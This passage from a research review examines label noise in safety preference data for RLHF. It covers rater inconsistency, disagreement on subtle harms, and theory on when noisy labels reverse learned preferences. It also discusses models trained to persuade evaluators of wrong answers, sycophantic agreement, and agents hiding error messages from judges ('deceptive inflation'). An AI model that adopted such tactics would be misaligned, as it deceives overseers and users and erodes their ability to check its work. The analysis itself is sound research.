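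The 13 points are the gap in average ratings between the more and less consistent halves, although the paper's summary describes them as the shift caused by filtering. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by half as much, about 6.6 points. The 18.6% of verdicts reported as changed may include changes that filtering out inconsistent raters didn't cause. The detailed results list 17 prompts whose verdicts changed when only consistent raters voted and 11 whose verdicts changed when only inconsistent raters voted. Seventeen would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, whereas the two counts together would be 18.6% of about 150.

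A larger problem is that strict raters can look consistent because the scale stops at 100. Suppose two people each rate five harmless prompts at 0, then rate five weapons prompts of increasing severity. The strict rater gives all five weapons prompts 100, so the scores have no variance within the weapons theme and the ratio is 0. The other rater gives them 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and would give the same scores if asked again. These scores vary about as much within the theme as they do overall, so the ratio is slightly above 1. The measure would class the second rater as having weak preferences or none, even though that rater's scores are perfectly repeatable and give more information about severity than the strict rater's.

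The ratio compares each person with their own baseline, which corrects for raters who use a narrow part of the scale for everything, but not for strict raters whose scores cluster at the top on harmful themes and stay low elsewhere. In the example, the strict rater also has the higher average, 50 against 25, so the two people alone would produce the reported pattern. It is unclear how much of the −0.65 correlation arises this way. Checking the correlation with repeated prompts, or only with prompts that few people score near either end, would help separate unreliability from leniency.

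Even if less consistent raters are more permissive, they aren't necessarily wrong. Filtering changes which people vote, and the experiment has no gold label to show whether a changed verdict is a correction or a new mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Leniency alone does less damage to preference pairs than to ratings, because someone who scores everything 20 points lower than other people do will still put two answers in the same order. Leniency flips a preference only if it applies more to one answer than to the other, for example when a person is lenient only about technical language and only one answer uses it.

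In the same analysis, the researchers tried to predict the inconsistency ratio from people's demographics, politics and psychological traits, and found almost no relationship. In their statistical model, about half of the unexplained variation in the ratio came from the harm theme and only about a tenth from the individual rater, so screening out a few bad raters is unlikely to remove most of it. However, the theme effect could reflect real differences between prompts rather than rating errors, since a theme that mixes mild and extreme prompts should have more varied scores.

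### Would a richer noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that existing statistical models, such as versions of Bradley-Terry with separate error rates for each annotator and item, could fit the patterns they found. They argue that this isn't enough, because different causes call for different remedies. A developer should discard or downweight an answer with no opinion behind it, rewrite a question whose wording sways people, and preserve a genuine difference in values. They also argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean toward permissiveness.

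The argument about remedies is the stronger one. Labels split evenly when people have no opinion about a pair, and also when they have a firm preference but half the labels are flipped. Only the second case has a preference to recover. A more flexible error rate can't distinguish the two cases without additional information, such as answers to repeated questions.

The argument about direction works only against models that use a single flip rate for both labels. A model with separate rates for A and B can represent a lean toward the more harmful answer, though estimating those rates is a separate problem.

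Ghafouri and colleagues also consider whether the inconsistencies came from raters not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks and vary with wording and content. The checks make pure carelessness less likely, but raters could still have read carefully when the task was easy and skimmed when it was technical, which would itself be content-dependent noise.

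### Agreement on different kinds of harm

If raters mostly disagree about borderline cases, the damage to training should be limited. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that disagreements follow this pattern. Six students with training in language processing labelled difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, as completely safe, uncertain but safe, uncertain but harmful, or completely harmful. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, which is roughly what boundary-consistent noise would produce.

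Neighbouring levels can still be on opposite sides of the line between safe and harmful, since "uncertain but safe" is next to "uncertain but harmful". After the researchers reduced the labels to safe and harmful, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two labels were about equally common, this means that two students disagreed about 22% of the time on safe versus harmful, the distinction that matters for training. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose prompts that were hard for a set of automated classifiers.

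The students' labels also differed from the dataset's original labels on 27.5% of prompts. Adversarial prompts hide a request inside a story, a role-play or some other innocent frame. Of these, 18.7% were labelled "safe" in the original dataset but "harmful" by the students, compared with 7.0% of other prompts. Ferrao and colleagues think this difference arose because the disguises fooled automated labellers more often than they fooled people.

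Of all the results on single items, this one looks most like the invented case in which errors gather on subtle harms. It isn't proof, because the students' labels aren't a gold standard. Students disagreed with one another nearly as often as they disagreed with the dataset, and disguised prompts may be harder for everyone. There is modest evidence that the new labels are better: a classifier trained on them scored 0.811 on outside tests, against 0.800 for one trained on the original labels for the same prompts. (The score, F1, combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

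Raters with relevant expertise also disagree about subtle harms. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) examines chatbot answers that could harm disabled people, such as telling a blind cook to check an egg by touching a hot pan. Four people with experience of disability rated 525 answers, with two of them judging each answer. The two raters disagreed on 143 answers (27%). Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest on answers that expressed pity (kappa of 0.09) or ignored a relevant disability (0.18).

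Kappa falls when one label is rare, even if raters seldom disagree, so those low values don't necessarily mean high error rates. The share of disputed answers was highest in two other categories, denial of human rights and advice to hide a disability, at 33% each. The two categories with the lowest kappa also had only about 30 answers each. A fifth rater, with experience in testing AI systems for harmful behaviour, settled the disputes and found 57 of the 143 answers harmful. Kim and colleagues regard much of the disagreement as a real dispute over what counts as harm, which is consistent with all four original raters having relevant experience.

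Harm that people don't notice can disappear from a dataset before training begins. *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests AI systems in management roles, asked people to compare a harmful option with a safer one in each scenario. A rating of 1 meant that the intended harmful option was much more harmful, and 4 meant that neither was worse. Scenarios about small injuries averaged 2.12, whereas those about loneliness or isolation averaged 3.75, which is almost neutral. *ManagerBench* used these ratings to limit its main test to scenarios that people clearly saw as harmful.

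Such filtering is sensible for a benchmark that needs uncontroversial answers. In training data, it would remove many of the pairs on which people miss a harm and make the labeling look more reliable than it was on the full set. But a neutral average doesn't prove that people missed a harm, because the loneliness scenarios may have been less harmful or less convincing than their writers intended.

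There is some evidence that ordinary raters notice subtle harms in images. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) gathered 5,372 comments from 637 people who rated AI-generated images for safety. The prompts were written to get past safety filters, and many sounded innocent, but people still often noticed the problem. Among those who rated an image made from the prompt "A secretary sitting on the table", 19 marked it as sexual, 18 marked it as a stereotype, and only four called it harmless.

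They also made the opposite mistake. Some treated a distorted face as a sign of pain, and 28 marked a picture of a man covered in red paint as violent, though the prompt said it was paint. As in DICES, some people judged the prompt despite instructions to focus on the output. The comments suggest that nudity sometimes drew attention away from stereotypes, perhaps because it is easier to recognise. Someone comparing two answers might therefore reject one with an obvious minor harm and pick one with a serious but less obvious harm. The study didn't test this, because people judged one image at a time.

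AI judges also differ by type of harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, found that three automated safety judges agreed with one another only moderately to substantially, with kappas of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. Each was more sensitive to some subcategories of harm than the others were. Their overall trends were similar when averaged over many answers, but training uses individual labels, so a judge's failure to detect one subcategory would affect the trained model. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that AI labels have low noise and high bias. The comparison doesn't show which judge is right about which harm.

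### Measurements on preference pairs

Nearly all of these results concern ratings of single items, and comparisons seem to be harder. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a large safety dataset, crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% on which of two answers was more harmless. Random clicking between two options would produce 50% agreement. Some of the drop must come from close calls, such as pairs of equally safe answers, which agreement rates can't separate from errors.

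Few researchers have measured error directly on safety preference pairs, and there seems to be no published breakdown by how subtle the harm is. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's preference data, relabelled 4,000 examples from the harmlessness portion. It notes that having to choose between two replies makes these conversations hard to evaluate.

The most useful measurement comes from medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed choices by more than 736 clinicians who compared pairs of answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote each one. The clinicians also scored both answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities, so a preference label can be checked against the same person's view of which answer was safer.

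Across 5,162 comparisons, clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less harmless 4.0% of the time and the one they had scored as more harmless 54.0% of the time. In the other 42.0%, they had given both answers the same harmlessness score. Excluding ties, they chose the answer they had scored lower about 7% of the time for harmlessness and about 3% for accuracy.

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety, emphasising that in 46.0% of comparisons the chosen answer was no more harmless than the rejected one. Most of those comparisons were ties, in which the clinicians judged both answers equally harmless. When they did see a difference, their preferences followed it about 93% of the time. This suggests that the labels more often lack information about safety than contain wrong information about it.

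The 7% probably underestimates the error rate against an independent standard. A clinician who overlooks a dangerous dose will both prefer the answer and score it as harmless, so the two judgements will agree. Asking one person for both judgements detects cases in which people knowingly chose the less harmless answer, perhaps because it was more useful overall, but it can't detect the sincere mistakes that matter most for subtle harms.

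Elhassan and colleagues report the contradiction rate only for all specialties together, so it is also unknown whether the contradictions are concentrated in particular content. They do report answer quality by specialty, and clinicians found 38% of answers in pathology harmful or inaccurate, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. But those are error rates for the models, and a specialty with many bad answers could still have accurate labels if clinicians reliably picked the better answer.

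In the study, a statistical model that used only length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than one that used only accuracy and harmlessness. This suggests that presentation may decide a comparison when safety doesn't. These qualities overlap, though, since a complete answer is often a more accurate one, and the clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves. Still, if presentation guides the choice when people see no difference in safety, it may also do so when they have missed one.

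## When a persuasive answer causes the error

If judges who miss a danger go by presentation, a well-presented dangerous answer can cause its own mislabelling. Suppose the answer recommending a dangerous dose also cites a clinical trial that never took place. More judges will now pick that answer, which raises the flip rate even though the question is no harder and the doses are the same.

Persuasive answers differ from ordinary sources of difficulty because a language model's answers change during training in whatever direction judges reward. A blurred photograph also causes mistakes, but the photographs in a dataset don't get blurrier as training goes on.

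Confident wrong advice often persuades people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. A chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time if they never learned the right answers, and 21% of the time if they did. Arguing for the right answer helped only when participants were already very confident. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

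Labellers who never learn which of their labels were wrong are in a similar position to the participants without feedback. But these chatbots were instructed to persuade, and the experiment measured changes of mind after a conversation. It doesn't show how often ordinary answers mislead someone comparing two of them.

### How training feeds the error

Persuasive errors can build on themselves in four steps:

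1. Judges approve some convincing wrong answers.
2. The reward model learns the features that these answers share, because those features help it predict the labels.
3. Training makes answers with those features more common, whether or not they are true.
4. The developer collects new comparisons from the trained model. These contain more convincing mistakes than the old ones did, so judges go wrong more often.

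The features can be superficial. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged dense answers with many references to be good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Half of a model's answers to medical questions are correct, 45% contain a plain mistake and 5% contain a persuasive one. When judges compare a correct answer with a mistaken one, they prefer a plain mistake 10% of the time and a persuasive mistake 60% of the time. A reward model that matches these rates scores persuasive mistakes 0.4 points above correct answers, and plain mistakes 2.2 points below them. Applying the exact solution to the RLHF problem with β at 0.5, and starting each round from the model that the previous round produced, gives these results:

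| | Correct answers | Plain mistakes | Persuasive mistakes | Flip rate when a correct answer meets a mistaken one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 15% |
| After one round | 81% | 1% | 18% | 58% |
| After two rounds | 66% | Almost none | 34% | 60% |
| After three rounds | 47% | Almost none | 53% | 60% |

The first round of training raises accuracy from 50% to 81%, but nearly all the remaining mistakes are persuasive, and further training makes the model worse. The judges still go wrong on 10% of plain mistakes and 60% of persuasive ones, as they did at the start, so f(x) is the same function and only the items have changed. An audit of the original data would have correctly found a flip rate of 15%, but the rate for the new data is much higher.

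The outcome depends heavily on how often judges prefer persuasive mistakes. If the rate were 40% instead of 60%, one round of training would reduce those mistakes from 5% of answers to 4%. The flip rate would still rise from 13% to 34%, because plain mistakes would disappear faster.

### Evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early controlled test of whether training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. The researchers asked people to judge outputs from the same model before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had produced each one, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

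In the reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, then argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The gold labels for the reading task came from readers with no time limit, and those for the programming task came from a full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

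For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts about similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

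| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The bottom row comes closest to isolating persuasion because it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the difference must lie in the outputs. Evaluators' comments suggest that the model sometimes argued for both answers at once or invented irrelevant evidence before training, and that afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its programs became harder to read and better at passing the kind of test that people write. One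 program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the errors, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the programming result comes from only ten people, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues measured correctness, not harm. Their evaluators also judged one output at a time, so the error rates aren't flip rates for preference pairs. An evaluator who approves a wrong program might still prefer a correct one after seeing both.

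### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code for the reading task cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of examples didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. The reward models never received the passages. The model therefore had no way to learn which answers were true and could only learn to argue more convincingly.

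They reran the experiment with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they again left out the text missing from the original but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They found that the code cut off about 30% of the programming problems, and they suspect that a limit on output length encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they write in *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the programming result. In a reply there, the original researchers say such truncation is common. They also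 say they deliberately withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model, because people with limited time can't check long texts either.

The critique is convincing about the reading task. That experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, although people did approve more of the trained model's wrong answers. Across the original and corrected runs, training made the model more accurate when the reward model could check an argument against the passage. When it couldn't, training could improve only how the arguments were presented. Real preference data probably include both situations, so the pressure toward persuasion should be strongest on content that judges can't check.

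Later studies give partial support. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and misleading language became more common. On political questions, for example, weasel words increased by about 10%. These increases don't prove that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

*Human-AI Interaction* (2026) asked students to judge answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini models to problems about digital circuits. On seven problems that none of the models solved, the students marked a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgements. People studying a subject can clearly miss newer models' mistakes. But the study has no comparison from before RLHF, so it can't show that training made the mistakes more convincing.

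### Answers that agree with the user

An answer can win approval by telling users that they are right, which researchers call sycophancy when the agreement is undeserved. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model then predicted the human choice from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

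A second experiment used 266 misconceptions, some from a podcast that debunks health and wellness claims. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. The endorsement was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a preference model. Workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 favoured the endorsement on 45% of the hardest ones. When the correction came without an explanation, it favoured the endorsement on 95% of all the misconceptions, so whether a true answer is preferred also depends on how well it is written.

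But agreement is often deserved, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded whether the user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. They measured the share of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
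|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries, shows almost no overall preference for agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preference is strong when the user has a fact right and weak when the user makes an invalid moral claim, which is roughly what a developer would want. Only Chatbot Arena shows a strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin in favor of agreement rises from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and falls from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. These results are good evidence that the bias varies with the content and with how the developer collects the labels, though they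 give little support to the claim that human feedback always teaches flattery.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias in the labels becomes a bias in behaviour. For prompts in which the user believes something false, they compare answers that agree with answers that correct the user. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average reward for agreeing exceeds the average reward for correcting exactly when this quantity is positive:

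bias = average over such pairs of ln[ P(agreement wins) / P(correction wins) ]

A small amount of optimisation then makes agreement more common. Because the average is over log-odds, a few comparisons in which judges firmly reject the false answer can outweigh many mild errors. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, very good correction only 2% of the time. The first nine comparisons contribute 3.65 in total and the tenth contributes −3.89, so the bias is slightly negative.

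Shapira and colleagues added a false belief to each of a set of prompts, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where rewards favoured agreement and decreased on the others.

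This is direct evidence that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward, whatever its direction. The bias needn't come from human labels, because a reward model may also favour a false answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Sharma and colleagues also found mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same preference model to choose the best of many answers reduced others.

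### Judges who see only part of what happened

An agent that hides its error messages takes advantage of what the judge can't see. Lang and colleagues prove that such problems follow whenever training finds behaviour that looks best to the judge but isn't best. For any behaviour, on average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The behaviour that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the behaviour that is best, so the judge must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, such as when an agent hides error messages, though it doesn't require any intention to deceive. They call the second case overjustification, where the agent sacrifices real value to make its good work visible.

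Making judges more suspicious isn't a complete solution, because it can lead to overjustification. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can install a package silently or print a long log that the user doesn't want. A judge who suspects that silence means the agent skipped the installation will reward the log.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a fixed relationship between what happens and what the judge sees. It also applies to DPO, since the problem lies in the preferences. Someone reading a chatbot's answer sees all of the text but not the facts behind it, such as whether a cited trial took place. The analysis leaves out systems whose output directly reports to the judge how well things went, although persuasive text may contain such a report.

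### From persuasive errors to a harmful model

For this process to make a model more harmful, several things have to be true together:

1. Some harmful answers look better to judges than the safe alternatives. This is plausible for wrong doses, insecure code and bad legal advice, where the harm depends on a fact that the judge may not know. It is much less plausible for bomb-making instructions, which judges can recognise however well they are written.
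2. Judges choose those answers often enough for the reward model to score them higher. The evidence here is weakest, because the experiments measure false beliefs, wrong programs and undeserved agreement, not choices between a safe answer and a persuasive harmful one.
3. The reward model applies what it has learned to new answers. Reward models do favour agreement on many prompts with a false premise, but training on plain harms might teach them enough to recognise some subtle ones.
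4. The language model can produce such answers, and training makes them more common. The experiments on choosing the highest-scoring answer support this well.
5. Later checks miss the change. This is likely if the developer relies on similar judges, and unlikely if experts or reliable tests cover the same content.

If all five hold, the model will give more harmful answers on that content, even if its average safety score improves. A failure at any step would weaken or prevent this effect.

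### Time, expertise and AI help

More time would probably have helped Wen and colleagues' evaluators with the reading task, since the gold labels came from people who read the same passages without a time limit. The researchers didn't vary the time allowed, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Extra time helps less when the judge needs a fact that isn't in front of them, unless they can look it up.

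Experts know some of those facts, but they miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

AI help may be least reliable where judges need it most. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that an AI fact-checker was less accurate than human raters when it had low confidence. Persuasive evidence can also mislead the AI. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5's score at the hardest level fell from 0.95 to 0.25 over five rounds of refining deceptive evidence, almost as steeply as the much older GPT-3.5's. If an assistant and a judge are both misled by the same invented trial, the assistant's help will make the judge more confident without correcting the error.

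Another objection, that developers no longer depend on lay raters, is partly right. AI systems already supplied the harmlessness labels for Claude 2, and problems with checkable solutions may need no judge at all. But a model can still exploit whatever replaces the raters. Wen and colleagues trained their programming model on two automatic tests, without any human labels, and people still found its mistakes harder to catch.

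AI judges can also reward undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading rules, then trained a small model with them. Rules that emphasised a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that suppressed it. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it. An AI judge can therefore avoid this bias if its rules are good, but it will apply a mistaken rule to every comparison.

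## What content-dependent noise does to the learned preference

In the example of persuasive mistakes, training made those mistakes more common when judges preferred them 60% of the time, and slightly less common when judges preferred them 40% of the time. For ordinary classification, a theorem explains why 50% is the dividing line. If fewer than half the labels are wrong for each kind of content, a flexible enough model with enough data still learns the right answer everywhere, even if some kinds have much higher error rates than others. If more than half are wrong for some content, the model learns the wrong answer for that content. Reward models don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, and they can learn a wrong ranking even when every flip rate is below 50%.

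### A guarantee below one half

For instance-dependent noise, where f(x) is below one half on every item, Menon and colleagues prove that the classifier with the fewest errors on clean labels also has the fewest errors on noisy labels. They also prove that a classifier close to the best on noisy labels can't be too far from the best on clean ones:

clean regret ≤ noisy regret / (1 − 2 f_max)

Regret is the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate. Clean regret is measured against the correct labels, and noisy regret against the labels with errors. The highest flip rate on any item, f_max, limits how far the two can differ. Clean regret is at most 1.67 times noisy regret when f_max is 20%, but it can be up to ten times noisy regret when f_max is 45%.

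The proof applies the earlier formula for a constant flip rate to each item separately. The noise multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2f(x), which is positive here, so the more likely label stays the same. The best classifier picks that label, so the noise doesn't change its choice.

The bound comes from comparing the regret of a wrong choice under clean and noisy labels. If 90% of clean labels favour A, a classifier that picks B is wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, a regret of 80 percentage points. At a flip rate of 20%, only 74% of noisy labels favour A, and the regret from picking B falls to 48 points, which is 80 × (1 − 0.4). Dividing an item's noisy regret by 1 − 2f(x) recovers its clean regret, and dividing by the smallest such factor gives an upper bound that holds for every item.

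This is reassuring about the milder kinds of content-dependent noise, such as the errors of tired judges who sometimes guess on long answers.

But noise also hides a model's mistakes. Suppose 10% of pairs concern a medication dose, the better answer in each is certain, and judges mislabel 45% of them. A model that gets all of these pairs wrong has a clean regret of 10 points. Its noisy regret is only one point, because it agrees with 45% of the labels on those pairs and a perfect model would agree with 55%. A developer who tests the model on new labels from the same judges could easily dismiss that one-point gap as chance.

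### What the guarantee assumes

The best classifier stays the same only if the model can classify each item independently. A more limited model has to trade errors on some items against errors on others, and content-dependent noise changes how much each item counts in that tradeoff. Menon and colleagues show this for a simple linear model, in which noise multiplies each item's influence by 1 − 2f(x), so items with high flip rates count for less.

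Suppose a model can compare answers only by their tone. In 40 of 100 pairs, the more reassuring answer is better, and in the other 60 it contains a subtle danger that many judges miss.

| | Pairs | Flip rate | Clean labels for the reassuring answer | Noisy labels for the reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring answer is better | 40 | 5% | 40 | 38 |
| Reassuring answer is worse | 60 | 40% | 0 | 24 |
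| All pairs | 100 | 26% | 40 | 62 |

If tone is all the model can use, preferring the blunter answer is the better rule, and the model would learn it from clean labels. It would learn to prefer the reassuring answer from the noisy labels, even though both flip rates are below one half. If the flip rate were a constant 26%, about 45 labels would favor the reassuring answer, and the model would still learn the better rule.

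A large language model can represent much more than tone, but it may still settle on a simple feature that explains most of the labels, so the example is relevant to large models too. There is also an exception for limited models. Menon and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if some model of the limited kind gets every clean label right, minimising the number of errors on noisy labels still finds a model that does so.

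The guarantee also requires enough data, and the amount grows quickly as the flip rate nears one half. On a clear case with a 5% flip rate, a single label is right 95% of the time. Reaching the same accuracy by majority vote takes about 65 independent labels at a 40% flip rate and about 270 at 45%. Since most preference pairs have only one label, a reward model has to pool labels from similar pairs, which works only if it can identify which pairs are similar.

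The choice of loss also matters. Menon and colleagues prove their bound for symmetric losses, whose values for the two labels add to a constant. Other losses are also safe if minimising them finds the best classifier for the noisy labels. The usual reward-model loss would meet this condition if the model could assign any probability to any pair, but a model that scores answers one at a time can't do that.

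### Above one half

When f(x) exceeds one half, the learned preference reverses, and a model that fits the labels better prefers the worse answer more reliably. Testing on new labels from the same judges wouldn't reveal the problem. On the subtle harms in the invented example, a model that always picks the harmful answer would agree with 60% of new labels, while one that always picks the safer answer would agree with 40%, so a developer comparing the two on these labels would choose the harmful model.

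With only a few labels, a model might learn the right preference by luck. More data makes that less likely. Majority voting has the same effect on a single pair, as these chances of a wrong majority show for judges who err independently:

| Flip rate | 1 judge | 5 judges | 25 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% | Almost none |
| 40% | 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% | 98% |

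Voting can therefore lower a dataset's overall error rate while making its most dangerous errors more common. If five judges labelled each pair in the invented example, with the same error rates as before, the majority would be wrong on about one of the 900 plain harms and 68 of the 100 subtle ones. The overall error rate would fall from 10% to 6.9%, but the error rate on subtle harms would rise from 60% to 68%.

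Voting helps less when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose 15% of pairs mislead every judge, and each judge independently gets about 6% of the remaining pairs wrong. The average flip rate is then about 20%, for which the table gives a majority error of 5.8%. But the majority of five would be wrong on about 15% of pairs, and adding judges would hardly change that. If judges always erred together, five votes would contain no more information than one.

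Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels will also put most answers in the right order. But they assume that annotators are right at least half the time, which rules out reversals, and their result applies only to models that agree with more than 85% of the labels. If judges mislabel 20% of clear cases at random, even a perfect model would agree with only 80% of new labels on those cases.

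### Distorted reward sizes

Noise shrinks reward gaps even when the flip rate is below one half. A clean preference probability of 0.9 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 2.20. At a flip rate of 20%, the probability falls to 0.74 and the gap to 1.05.

This doesn't matter for choosing the highest-scoring of several answers, which, as Sun and colleagues point out, depends only on their order. But the size of the gap affects the result in RLHF, which penalizes drift from the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a safe answer and a harmful one, and the constant β in the exact RLHF solution is 0.5. Training on the clean gap would reduce the harmful answer's share to 1.2%, while training on the noisy gap would reduce it only to 11%.

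Noise also limits how strongly a reward model can penalise harm. If informed judges would never choose the harmful answer, the reward gap has no upper limit with clean labels, but with noisy labels it can't exceed ln((1 − f)/f). That limit is 2.94 at a flip rate f of 5%, 1.39 at 20% and 0.41 at 40%. A trivial but obvious harm can therefore receive a larger penalty than a subtle, lethal one. If a reward model adds up separate learned scores for each quality, a helpfulness advantage of 0.5 would outweigh a lethal mistake that judges overlook 40% of the time.

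Correcting these distortions requires knowing each item's flip rate. Without it, even the order of items by confidence can be wrong. In an example from Menon and colleagues, the flip rate is half the clean probability. An item with a clean probability of 0.95 then has a noisy probability of 0.52, while one with a clean probability of 0.75 has a noisy probability of 0.56, so the clearer case looks less certain. Boundary-consistent noise can't cause this reversal, but noise from judges missing serious, subtle harms can.

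Learned rewards can still be fairly accurate on average when a developer's assumptions about judges are slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), using rewards inferred from task demonstrations instead of comparisons. They could construct tiny biases that caused huge reward errors, but only by placing them exactly on the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters was at most proportional to the average error in the model of human behaviour. However, a serious error confined to rare content adds little to an average.

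### Cut-offs for cautious decisions

Safety decisions often use a cut-off other than 50%. If a developer considers a missed harm four times as costly as a false alarm, a filter should block any answer with more than a 20% chance of being harmful. A filter trained on noisy labels estimates the noisy chance instead, so its cut-off has to change. Menon and colleagues show that a clean cut-off t becomes

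noisy cut-off = t + f(x)(1 − 2t)

The cut-off of 0.2 becomes 0.38 for content with a flip rate of 30% and 0.23 for content with a flip rate of 5%, so no single cut-off suits both. At 0.23, the filter would block everything in the first group, because even an answer that is certainly safe has a 30% chance of a "harmful" label there. At 0.38, it would let through answers in the second group with up to a 37% chance of being harmful.

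The shift disappears only when t is one half. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to a choice between two answers, but it applies to a cautious filter only if the developer knows the flip rate for each kind of content.

### One score for each answer

The theorem also assumes that the model can fit each pair separately. A reward model can't, because it gives each answer a single score that applies in every comparison. This restriction can reverse the learned preference on a pair even when most labels on every pair are correct.

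*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when judges compare every pair equally often and the data are unlimited, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. This ranking is the Borda count, a long-established voting rule. When the loss is at its minimum, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins in total, so the answer with the most actual wins must have the highest score.

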